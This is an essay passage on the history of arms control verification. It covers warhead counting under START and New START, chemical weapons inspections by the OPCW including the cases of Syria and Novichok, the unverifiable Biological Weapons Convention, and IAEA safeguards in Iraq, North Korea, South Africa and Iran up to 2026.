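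Long-range missiles were harder to oversee because the two sides meant to keep thousands of warheads. Finding one would not prove a violation, so someone had to count them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Verification*, the arms control lawyer John Rhinelander warned that rules strict enough to tell 6,000 warheads from 6,001 would be almost impossibly cumbersome. He suggested a tacit agreement to ignore violations too small to matter. The newspaper thought this might be politically impossible, since every Republican presidential candidate except George Bush had said that even the INF Treaty might not be verifiable.

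The 1991 START treaty dealt with this partly by counting each existing type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, which the two sides listed in a joint database, according to the State Department's *START Treaty*. Every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, however many it actually carried. A new type counted as carrying the largest number it had carried in a test. Inspectors could choose a missile and check that it carried no more than its listed number. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads under these rules, about half of what each had before.

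Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Soviet and American officials inspected troop exercises first, then medium-range missiles, and only later opened the front ends of missiles that could reach each other's capitals. By then, each side had some evidence that the other's inspectors would follow the rules.

New START, which took effect in 2011, replaced the fixed numbers with actual counts. Each side declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened the front of the missile but could cover the individual warheads, so that inspectors could count the objects without seeing their design. This is an example of managed access. If the hosts said an object was a decoy or other non-nuclear device, inspectors could verify this with a radiation detector.

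The treaty allowed up to ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and secretly adds two warheads to each of 100 of them, gaining 200 warheads. If inspectors check one missile chosen at random on each of ten visits, the chance that they miss every overloaded one is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. If the country adds two warheads to only ten missiles, the chance that they miss them all is about 71%, but the country gains only 20 warheads, against a limit of 1,550. Inspection was therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones. This calculation assumes that crews cannot remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrive, and the notice was kept short to prevent them from doing so.

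New START left two large gaps. Each bomber counted as one warhead no matter how many it could carry, so a fleet of 50 bombers with ten cruise missiles each would count as 50 warheads instead of 500. The treaty also did not cover warheads in storage. Gottemoeller explains that neither country had been willing to let foreign inspectors into the buildings where it stored them, and methods for identifying a warhead without revealing its design were still experimental.

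### Cruise missiles at sea

The superpowers never agreed on inspections for nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. In December 1987 Nitze listed the missiles among the unresolved problems of START. They were small, and a nuclear version could look just like a conventional one from the outside. A navy could move them between ships or fire them from the same tubes as other weapons.

Private scientists tried to show that detection was possible. In July 1989, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had set up the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, arranged an experiment on the Black Sea. The Soviet navy let American scientists place a gamma-ray detector on a launch tube holding a nuclear cruise missile aboard the cruiser *Slava*. The detector picked up radiation characteristic of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The Americans calculated that it could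 have identified the warhead from about four metres away. Soviet scientists in a helicopter detected the warhead's neutrons from tens of metres away.

At 40 metres the signal would be at most a hundredth as strong as at four metres, because radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance and the air absorbs some of it. A navy could also shield a warhead to hide it. Inspectors would have had to board ships and submarines and stand beside the launch tubes, and even then they could have vouched only for the tubes they checked that day.

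The US Navy did not want inspectors on its ships because its policy was to neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, and a working inspection system would have ended that policy. The instrument could tell identical-looking missiles apart at close range, but the Navy still refused access. Alongside START, the two governments settled for declaring each year how many long-range nuclear cruise missiles they had at sea, up to 880 each, with no inspections. In the autumn of 1991, Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would take such weapons off their ships, and neither asked to verify the other's promise.

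### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. In *New New START or New Finish?*, a November episode of the podcast *Arms Control Wonk*, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked how anyone could carry out inspections during a conventional war. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He said Russia would keep to the numerical limits, but the two countries stopped exchanging data on individual missiles.

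The United States soon became less sure of its count of Russian warheads. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit of 1,550 warheads during parts of 2024. The department was confident that there had been no large violation, the kind that would have mattered most militarily, but without inspectors the United States could no longer say whether Russia was complying.

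New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant there was no dialogue.

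In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state media article *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026).

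Each side can still count the other's silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, and can watch missile tests. Satellite cameras are far better than in 1972, but the legal protection for this monitoring is weaker because New START has expired, and with it the bans on interfering with satellites and concealing launchers. The two sides have no agreed way to find out how many warheads are on a particular missile.

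That number could now change quickly. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news site, reported that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July 2026 that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. The United States has kept one warhead on each of about 400 silo-based missiles that it built to carry three. Russian satellite images would still show about 400 silos if it added two more warheads to each missile.

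## 1969 to 2026: Chemical weapons became inspectable and biological weapons did not

Satellites, which made the missile treaties possible, were little help against chemical and biological weapons. From above, a nerve gas factory can look like a pesticide factory, and a laboratory growing anthrax for a weapon can look like one growing it to test a vaccine. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war but left governments free to make and store them. When diplomats in Geneva turned to banning possession in the late 1960s, many expected one treaty to cover both.

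Britain proposed separating biological from chemical weapons in 1968, and in July 1969 it offered a draft ban on biological weapons alone. Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, admitted that nobody could verify such a ban in the usual sense. Medicine needed the same microbes, and a building no bigger than a large garage could produce a militarily significant quantity. Britain wanted the ban anyway, because few generals had much use for a weapon that worked slowly and might infect their own troops. But armies had used gas on a huge scale in the First World War and still prepared to use it, so a government that gave up its stocks would be at a disadvantage if an enemy kept some. Britain and the United States therefore said that a chemical ban needed verification, which nobody yet knew how to provide.

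In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, but kept the American chemical stockpile. The Soviet Union argued that a separate ban on biological weapons would reduce the pressure on governments to give up chemical weapons, but in March 1971 it accepted one. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto an investigation.

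So governments first banned the weapons that were harder to monitor. They accepted more doubt about compliance with the biological weapons ban because they thought a country that cheated would gain little from the weapons, but the Soviet leadership turned out to disagree.

### Ordinary factories

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses. Phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. Some plants also switch products within days, so an inspector who finds a plant making medicine cannot be sure what it made the week before.

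Companies also worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. A foreign chemist who walks through a plant and reads its records may learn its operating temperatures, catalysts and customers. Military bases posed a similar problem, since gas shells are stored in the same kind of bunker as other secret munitions.

For years the Soviet Union refused intrusive inspection. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty that would have let inspectors demand entry to government sites at short notice, and governments could not have refused. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted the principle. The United States then grew wary of such inspections, as it had with missile sites that summer, and in 1991 it proposed letting the host country limit what inspectors saw. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and governments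 began signing it in January 1993.

### Lists, declarations and visits

The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one if its owner intends to poison people with it, so a newly invented poison is illegal from the start. Because inspectors cannot see a purpose, the convention gives them lists of chemicals, called schedules, to work from. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes *Schedule 1* chemicals as having little or no peaceful purpose. The other schedules cover chemicals that industry uses more widely, and a final category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

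| Category | Main rule | Length of a routine visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as nerve agents | A state may hold one tonne at most, for research, medicine or protection | No limit |
| Schedule 2, with some industrial use | Plants declare amounts above thresholds that vary with the danger | Up to 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, with large industrial use | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year | Up to 24 hours |
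| Other organic chemicals | Plants declare production above 200 tonnes a year | Up to 24 hours |

The visit lengths come from GKToday's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a set of study notes. The OPCW is based in The Hague and has 193 member states. Its inspectors compare each declaration with the plant. For the more dangerous chemicals, they also add up what went in and what came out. If a plant bought 100 tonnes of a listed ingredient and its products, stocks and waste account for 90, its managers have to explain the other 10.

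Inspection is thorough at the riskiest plants and thin elsewhere. The OPCW has typically made about 240 industry inspections a year, and several thousand plants are open to inspection, so an ordinary plant may go many years without a visit. Routine inspections also start from what a government declares, and a government will not declare a secret plant.

*Challenge inspections* are meant to detect secret plants. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not, and the host may not refuse. The 41 states on the executive council can stop a request only if three quarters of them vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors then fly in and watch the exits while they negotiate access. The host can keep them at the perimeter, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Four and a half days is long enough to move some drums,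 but probably too short to remove every chemical trace from the pipes, drains and soil of a working plant.

*Managed access* made these inspections tolerable to governments with secrets. The host may cover equipment, switch off computers and remove sensitive papers. It may insist that inspectors test samples only for listed chemicals, and their instruments can be set to show only matches with a library of those chemicals. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing illegal is inside.

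The host can also let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of opening them all. Suppose a depot has 100 similar bunkers and inspectors may enter ten. If 20 of the bunkers contain gas shells, the inspectors have about a 90% chance of finding some. If only five do, the chance drops to about 42%. The host reveals only a tenth of its depot, but it runs a serious risk of being caught if it is hiding a large illegal stock.

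Governments tried out these rules before accepting them. From 1988 more than a dozen countries held trial inspections at their own chemical plants and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. Britain also staged practice challenge inspections at its own military sites, with one group of officials trying to find evidence and another trying to protect secrets. The British concluded that with preparation they could admit inspectors even to very sensitive places. The trials answered the objection that inspection would expose too much, but they were weaker evidence that inspectors would catch cheating, because none of the hosts was hiding a real weapons programme.

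### Why companies cooperated

The American chemical industry and its main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, helped design the inspections and lobbied for the treaty. They did so partly because some form of control was coming, and companies preferred rules they had helped to write. The industry's reputation had also suffered after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and companies did not want to be associated with poison gas as well. Makers of solvents and plastics earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, so a ban meant little more for them than paperwork and inspections.

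They also had a commercial reason to support the convention, which restricts sales of listed chemicals to countries outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.

Companies also wanted protection for the information inspectors learned. In a speech reproduced in *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the OPCW's deputy head still gave "intrusive verification measures" as the reason for the organisation's strict confidentiality policy.

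### What governments declared

The convention gave countries with chemical weapons until 2007 to destroy them, with a possible extension to 2012. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, missed the second deadline too. Former OPCW head Ahmet Uzumcu (2024) recalled that there was no legal basis for a further extension. After sometimes fierce debate, the members let destruction continue under closer scrutiny.

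The work took another 11 years, until the United States destroyed its last declared munitions in July 2023. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) described this as completing the destruction of all declared stockpiles worldwide. The stockpiles had totaled more than 72,000 tonnes in eight countries. Inspectors counted the munitions, stayed at the destruction plants while they operated, and checked what came out.

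The destruction of declared chemical weapons is probably the largest verified elimination of any class of weapon, and sceptics around 1970 would not have expected it. But the owners had told inspectors where the weapons were. Judging whether a declaration is complete is much harder, and inspectors have done it less well.

### What Syria left out

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country in response. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. According to OPCW (2024), these were taken abroad and destroyed under strict verification. In 2017, government forces used sarin again. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concluded that Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again.

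From 2014, OPCW inspectors compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and eventually listed 26 gaps and inconsistencies. They could show that the declaration was false, but they could not find the missing weapons while the government that had hidden them was in power. By March 2026 only seven of the 26 issues had been settled, and inspectors still had to visit more than 100 sites, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

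Progress came after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave the inspectors more than 50,000 pages of documents, and experts from the old programme told them where to look. In May 2026 they found a significant quantity of undeclared weapons, including 42 aerial bombs. The OPCW verified their destruction in August, the first in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Searchers also found another production facility and a previously unknown nerve-agent ingredient, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

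Even a cooperative host can lose evidence. In August 2025, former officials told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on Christmas Eve and destroyed them at a scrapyard.

A lack of money may now slow the search. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and it might have to pause destruction work in Syria (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

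### Novichok and the unused inspection

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone smeared a nerve agent on a door handle in Salisbury, England, poisoning the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. The agent belonged to the Novichok family, which was designed in the Soviet Union and was not on the convention's lists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and in 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

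An assassin needs only a tiny amount, far too little for inspectors visiting industrial plants to detect. The same is true of epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that it had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The inspection system aims to stop armies from building stockpiles, and these cases are little evidence that it fails to do so. But they do show that a state can keep a small weapons laboratory for years without inspectors finding it.

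Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with such suspicions, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no member had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Members preferred less confrontational arrangements, such as inviting OPCW experts to examine an attack on their own territory.

Members are understandably reluctant to request an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of a hidden site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state moved the evidence, that state can claim it has been cleared. It can also demand an inspection of the accuser in return. Members have further weakened inspections by neglecting practical preparations. By May 2025, 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information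 about radio frequencies, though the convention requires both.

Sudan is a recent test of chemical weapons inspection. The Washington Post reported that Sudan's authorities had built a secret stock of chlorine weapons and tested chlorine bombs. Chlorine is also used to purify drinking water, so finding it does not prove that a country has weapons. In March 2026 the head of the OPCW said that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such a case. By late November some members had asked for explanations under the article of the convention that also provides for challenge inspections, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and the executive council was still considering the matter.

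### Why the same design fails for microbes

Chemical weapons inspectors look for large quantities of material, because a useful military stock of nerve gas weighs many tonnes and requires ingredients that also weigh tonnes. Microbes multiply, so a government can keep a few vials and grow what it needs later. A bacterium that divides once an hour has more than 16 million descendants after a day. Inspectors cannot detect a missing vial by comparing inputs with outputs, and a government that destroys its stock can regrow it if it keeps a sample.

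Evidence also disappears faster, because laboratories routinely sterilise their equipment. Inspectors who have to wait four days to enter may find nothing left. If they do find a dangerous microbe, it may have an innocent origin. Anthrax bacteria, for example, live in soil in many countries.

Defensive research is the hardest part to inspect. The convention allows it, and scientists developing an anthrax vaccine need live anthrax to test the vaccine. To test a mask or detector, they may need to spread microbes through the air of a sealed chamber, as a weapons designer would. The only difference may be what the government intends to do next. Production far beyond what vaccines require, or equipment for filling bombs, can suggest a weapons programme, but a small one may have neither.

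Managed access also helps less with biological inspections. A company can let an inspector test for a listed nerve agent without revealing its products. But if the product is a microbe, a single sample may contain the whole trade secret, and the recipient can grow more of the microbe.

### The programme nobody caught

Soon after signing the 1972 convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work. Much of it went on in a network called Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

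In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson did not get to the city until 1992. It mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

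The West learned the size of the programme from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) counts this as a failure of a treaty that depended on states to report on themselves. It was also an intelligence failure, since spies and satellites had missed the scale of a programme that ran for almost two decades.

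Pasechnik's information led to the closest thing to a real test of biological inspection. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes. They saw test chambers and production capacity that were hard to explain as vaccine work, and a technician at one institute told the British microbiologist David Kelly that staff there worked with smallpox, which they were not supposed to have. Their hosts insisted that everything was defensive. Inspectors who knew where to look could evidently find strong signs of a large programme, but they could not make the Soviet government admit to it.

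A Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites that December. He later wrote that he saw no sign of an offensive programme, but that his superiors wanted a report that there was one.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, including to military sites. Western teams went to more civilian institutes in Russia, and Russian teams visited American sites such as Pfizer plants. The Russians treated ordinary pharmaceutical equipment as suspicious and argued that the Americans had as much to explain as Russia did. Russia never opened its main military biological sites, and the visits petered out in the mid-1990s. American drug companies remembered the Pfizer visits as a warning of what international inspectors might do to them.

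### The protocol Washington rejected

Other governments were meanwhile trying to give the convention an inspection system. Experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and thought no single one would be enough, but a combination could help. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a text of about 200 pages.

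It borrowed much from the chemical treaty. Governments would declare their defensive programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would visit a random selection of them and could investigate suspected violations elsewhere. But on routine visits, the host would largely decide what the visitors saw.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said redrafting could not save it. His government argued that a cheat could easily hide illegal work from such visits, while honest states would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. Much of that harm would have fallen on the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. American officials also feared that a cheating country could pass an inspection and cite it as proof of innocence.

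Britain and most of its European partners thought the text was worth having because they believed declarations and visits would make a large programme harder to disguise, give intelligence agencies statements to check, and provide a legal way to visit a suspected site. They did not expect it to find every small laboratory. Some also blamed the United States for weakening the visits during the talks and then complaining that they were weak.

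The evidence favours each side on a different kind of cheating. Biopreparat's institutes were big, nominally civilian and full of equipment that was hard to justify. Visits under the protocol might well have raised the alarm years before Pasechnik defected, although Moscow could have moved the most damning work to closed military bases. There is some support from Iraq too, where UN inspectors discovered in the mid-1990s that the government had imported far more nutrient for growing microbes than the country's hospitals could use, which helped force it to admit a weapons programme. But those inspectors had much stronger powers than the protocol offered, and Iraq had recently lost a war.

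The American objection was sound for small programmes. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing a few grams of anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. The laboratory was the kind of place a government would have declared under the protocol, and visiting inspectors would probably have found nothing wrong.

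American defensive work also showed how hard it is to judge a country's intentions from outside. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that US agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial equipment, to see how easily a terrorist could do the same, and had planned to reproduce a Soviet strain of anthrax. The US government said the work was defensive and legal. American inspectors would have had good reason to worry if they had found the same projects in Russia.

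### An AI system that everyone can trust

For two decades the United States opposed resuming negotiations on a verification protocol, and the convention relied on voluntary annual reports that many members did not submit. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. The group works by consensus and was supposed to finish by the end of 2025.

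On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the United Nations would help, but did not explain what information the system would use, who would run it, or what would happen when it flagged a possible violation.

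States have still not agreed on a verification system. The working group missed its deadline and was still meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The task has also grown. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as those made worse by AI.

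AI could plausibly help with part of biological weapons verification. Software can compare declarations with satellite pictures, and with scientific papers and trade records in every language, to pick out a vaccine institute that buys far more equipment than its output requires. Such comparisons might have revealed something odd about Biopreparat. They would reveal much less about a secret programme that publishes nothing and buys little.

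Rare violations are also a problem because even an accurate detection system can flag mostly innocent laboratories. Suppose five of the 10,000 laboratories capable of illegal work are doing it. A system that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would flag four or five guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. Inspectors would have to visit every flagged laboratory, with enough access to distinguish weapons work from vaccine production, and the convention still has no inspectors.

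## 1991 to 2026: Finding undeclared nuclear work and checking warheads without revealing their design

Nuclear agreements, unlike the ban on biological weapons, had inspectors almost from the start. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made IAEA checks compulsory for every member except the five recognised nuclear powers. Under these checks, called *safeguards*, a government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit to compare the declaration with what they find. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

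At each plant the inspectors also work out a balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 35 and ends with 103 has 2 kilograms unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or the scales may be slightly off. The IAEA worries most about losses of a *significant quantity*, roughly what a government would need for a first bomb. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error would be ten significant quantities, so inspectors don't rely on the accounts alone.

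Even perfect accounts would have covered only what a government declared. The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but had never done so at an undeclared site before 1991. West Germany, Japan and other countries with large civilian industries had wanted inspections kept narrow, partly to protect commercial secrets. Every weapons programme the early system missed, Baker notes, became known or ended before it produced a bomb, though this was partly luck.

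### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was experimenting with uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same centre and building much larger plants elsewhere.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter atoms curve more sharply. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped it as wasteful and published much of the design. Few analysts in 1990 were looking for it. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had warned that inspectors might overlook a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle. The factory they overlooked in Iraq used a known method that everybody thought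 was obsolete.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors photographing trucks loaded with parts for the separators. In September, another team found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi officials held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days, trying to get the documents back.

Inspectors later learned that Iraq had also planned to use the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its research reactor fuel and build one bomb by the following spring. Inspectors who visited in November 1990 found the fuel untouched. With visits about six months apart, Iraq might have finished most of the work before anyone noticed that fuel was missing.

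### Particles on a cloth

Enrichment plants usually handle uranium as a gas, and a little of it escapes and settles as dust. An inspector can wipe a bench or a pipe with a clean cotton square, seal it in a bag and send it to a laboratory, where technicians search it for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The IAEA tested this method in the early 1990s and began using it routinely in the middle of the decade.

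A particle of uranium oxide that size weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains some 13 billion uranium atoms. Almost everywhere on earth, 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, so a natural particle would contain about 90 million of them. A particle of bomb-grade uranium, enriched to 90%, would contain more than 11 billion. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, can easily distinguish the two particles.

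Dust is also hard to remove. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before it let inspectors take samples there, and they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran had claimed that it developed its centrifuges by itself, but it now said the particles came from imported parts that were already contaminated. Two years later the IAEA examined parts from Pakistan, and the results largely supported this explanation. The samples had shown that Iran's original account of its centrifuges was false, but not that Iran was making bomb-grade uranium.

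Swipes from Iran's Fordow plant raised a similar question in 2023. Iran had declared that it was enriching uranium to 60%, but some particles were enriched to 83.7%. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA found nothing inconsistent with that explanation. A swipe shows what someone has handled in a room, but usually not how much, and an inspector has to be in the room to take it.

### The Additional Protocol

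In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model *Additional Protocol*, which governments can adopt on top of their safeguards agreements. Those that do must also declare their uranium mines, their factories for centrifuge parts, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. A government that cheats then has to falsify the whole chain of declarations consistently. If a country mines 200 tonnes of uranium and its declared plants receive 150, inspectors can ask about the rest.

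Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can take swipe samples, subject to managed access. To decide where to look, the IAEA studies commercial satellite images, trade data and scientific papers, and it accepts tips from national intelligence agencies. The tips are voluntary, so an agency can share only what suits its government. According to Baker, inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under the protocol than under the older agreements, because the visits are politically easier to arrange.

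More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But governments can refuse it, and those that cause the most concern are the most likely to refuse.

### North Korea's first declaration

In May 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in March 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors swiped surfaces inside the plant and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

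The samples could be dated. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemists remove the americium when they separate plutonium, so it then builds up again from zero. After *t* years

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two years and 16% after three. All plutonium from a single separation should give the same date, but the North Korean samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium. North Korea had evidently separated more plutonium than it admitted, though nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

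American satellite photographs then showed two sites that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had tried to disguise. The waste might have shown how much plutonium was missing, so in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced it was leaving the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from working out where each rod had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how the reactor had run. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

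Inspectors needed only months to show that North Korea's declaration was false, even though the country was closed and trying to deceive them. Other governments believed the finding but could not agree on any measure that would make North Korea open the two sites.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and inspectors began checking its declaration of nuclear material. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before it joined, which explained why it had so much highly enriched uranium.

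The inspectors had to judge whether the uranium they had weighed was all that South Africa had made. They used the enrichment plant's daily operating records, which dated back to the 1970s, to calculate how much the plant could have produced. The figures did not balance at first, and the plant's leftover uranium had to be measured again. The inspectors also interviewed people who had worked on the bombs. The government let them go wherever they asked, and they visited the buildings where the work had taken place and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

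The IAEA found no sign that South Africa had left anything out of its declaration, but it could not prove the declaration complete. South Africa had dismantled its bombs without outside witnesses and destroyed the design papers, and calculations from old records are never exact. But a government hiding a bomb would have needed years of false records that agreed with one another, with the leftover uranium and with the memories of its former staff.

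Much the same techniques were available in North Korea as in South Africa, but South Africa's government had decided it no longer wanted nuclear weapons and gained from being believed.

### Iran before and after the bombing

Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret, and the IAEA did not find it. An exiled opposition group exposed the programme in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Iran then applied the Additional Protocol for a little over two years without ratifying it, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021.

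Inspectors later detected uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* explains that in May 2025 the IAEA linked some of these sites to weapons work before 2003 and found that Iran had not accounted for all the material involved. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

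Until then inspectors had known the declared stock in detail. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. Of this, 440.9 kilograms were enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from bomb grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 of those 440.9 kilograms. If all 440.9 kilograms were at 60%, they would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities.

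No inspector has seen this material since. Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) that Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities, and that in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. They have still not seen the Isfahan plant. Reuters reports in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the agency told its members that month it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

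Satellite pictures help only a little. They have shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the 60% uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. In its usual solid form, the 440.9 kilograms would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub, although Iran would have to divide it among many small containers to avoid an accidental chain reaction. The agency also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has to enrich the uranium further.

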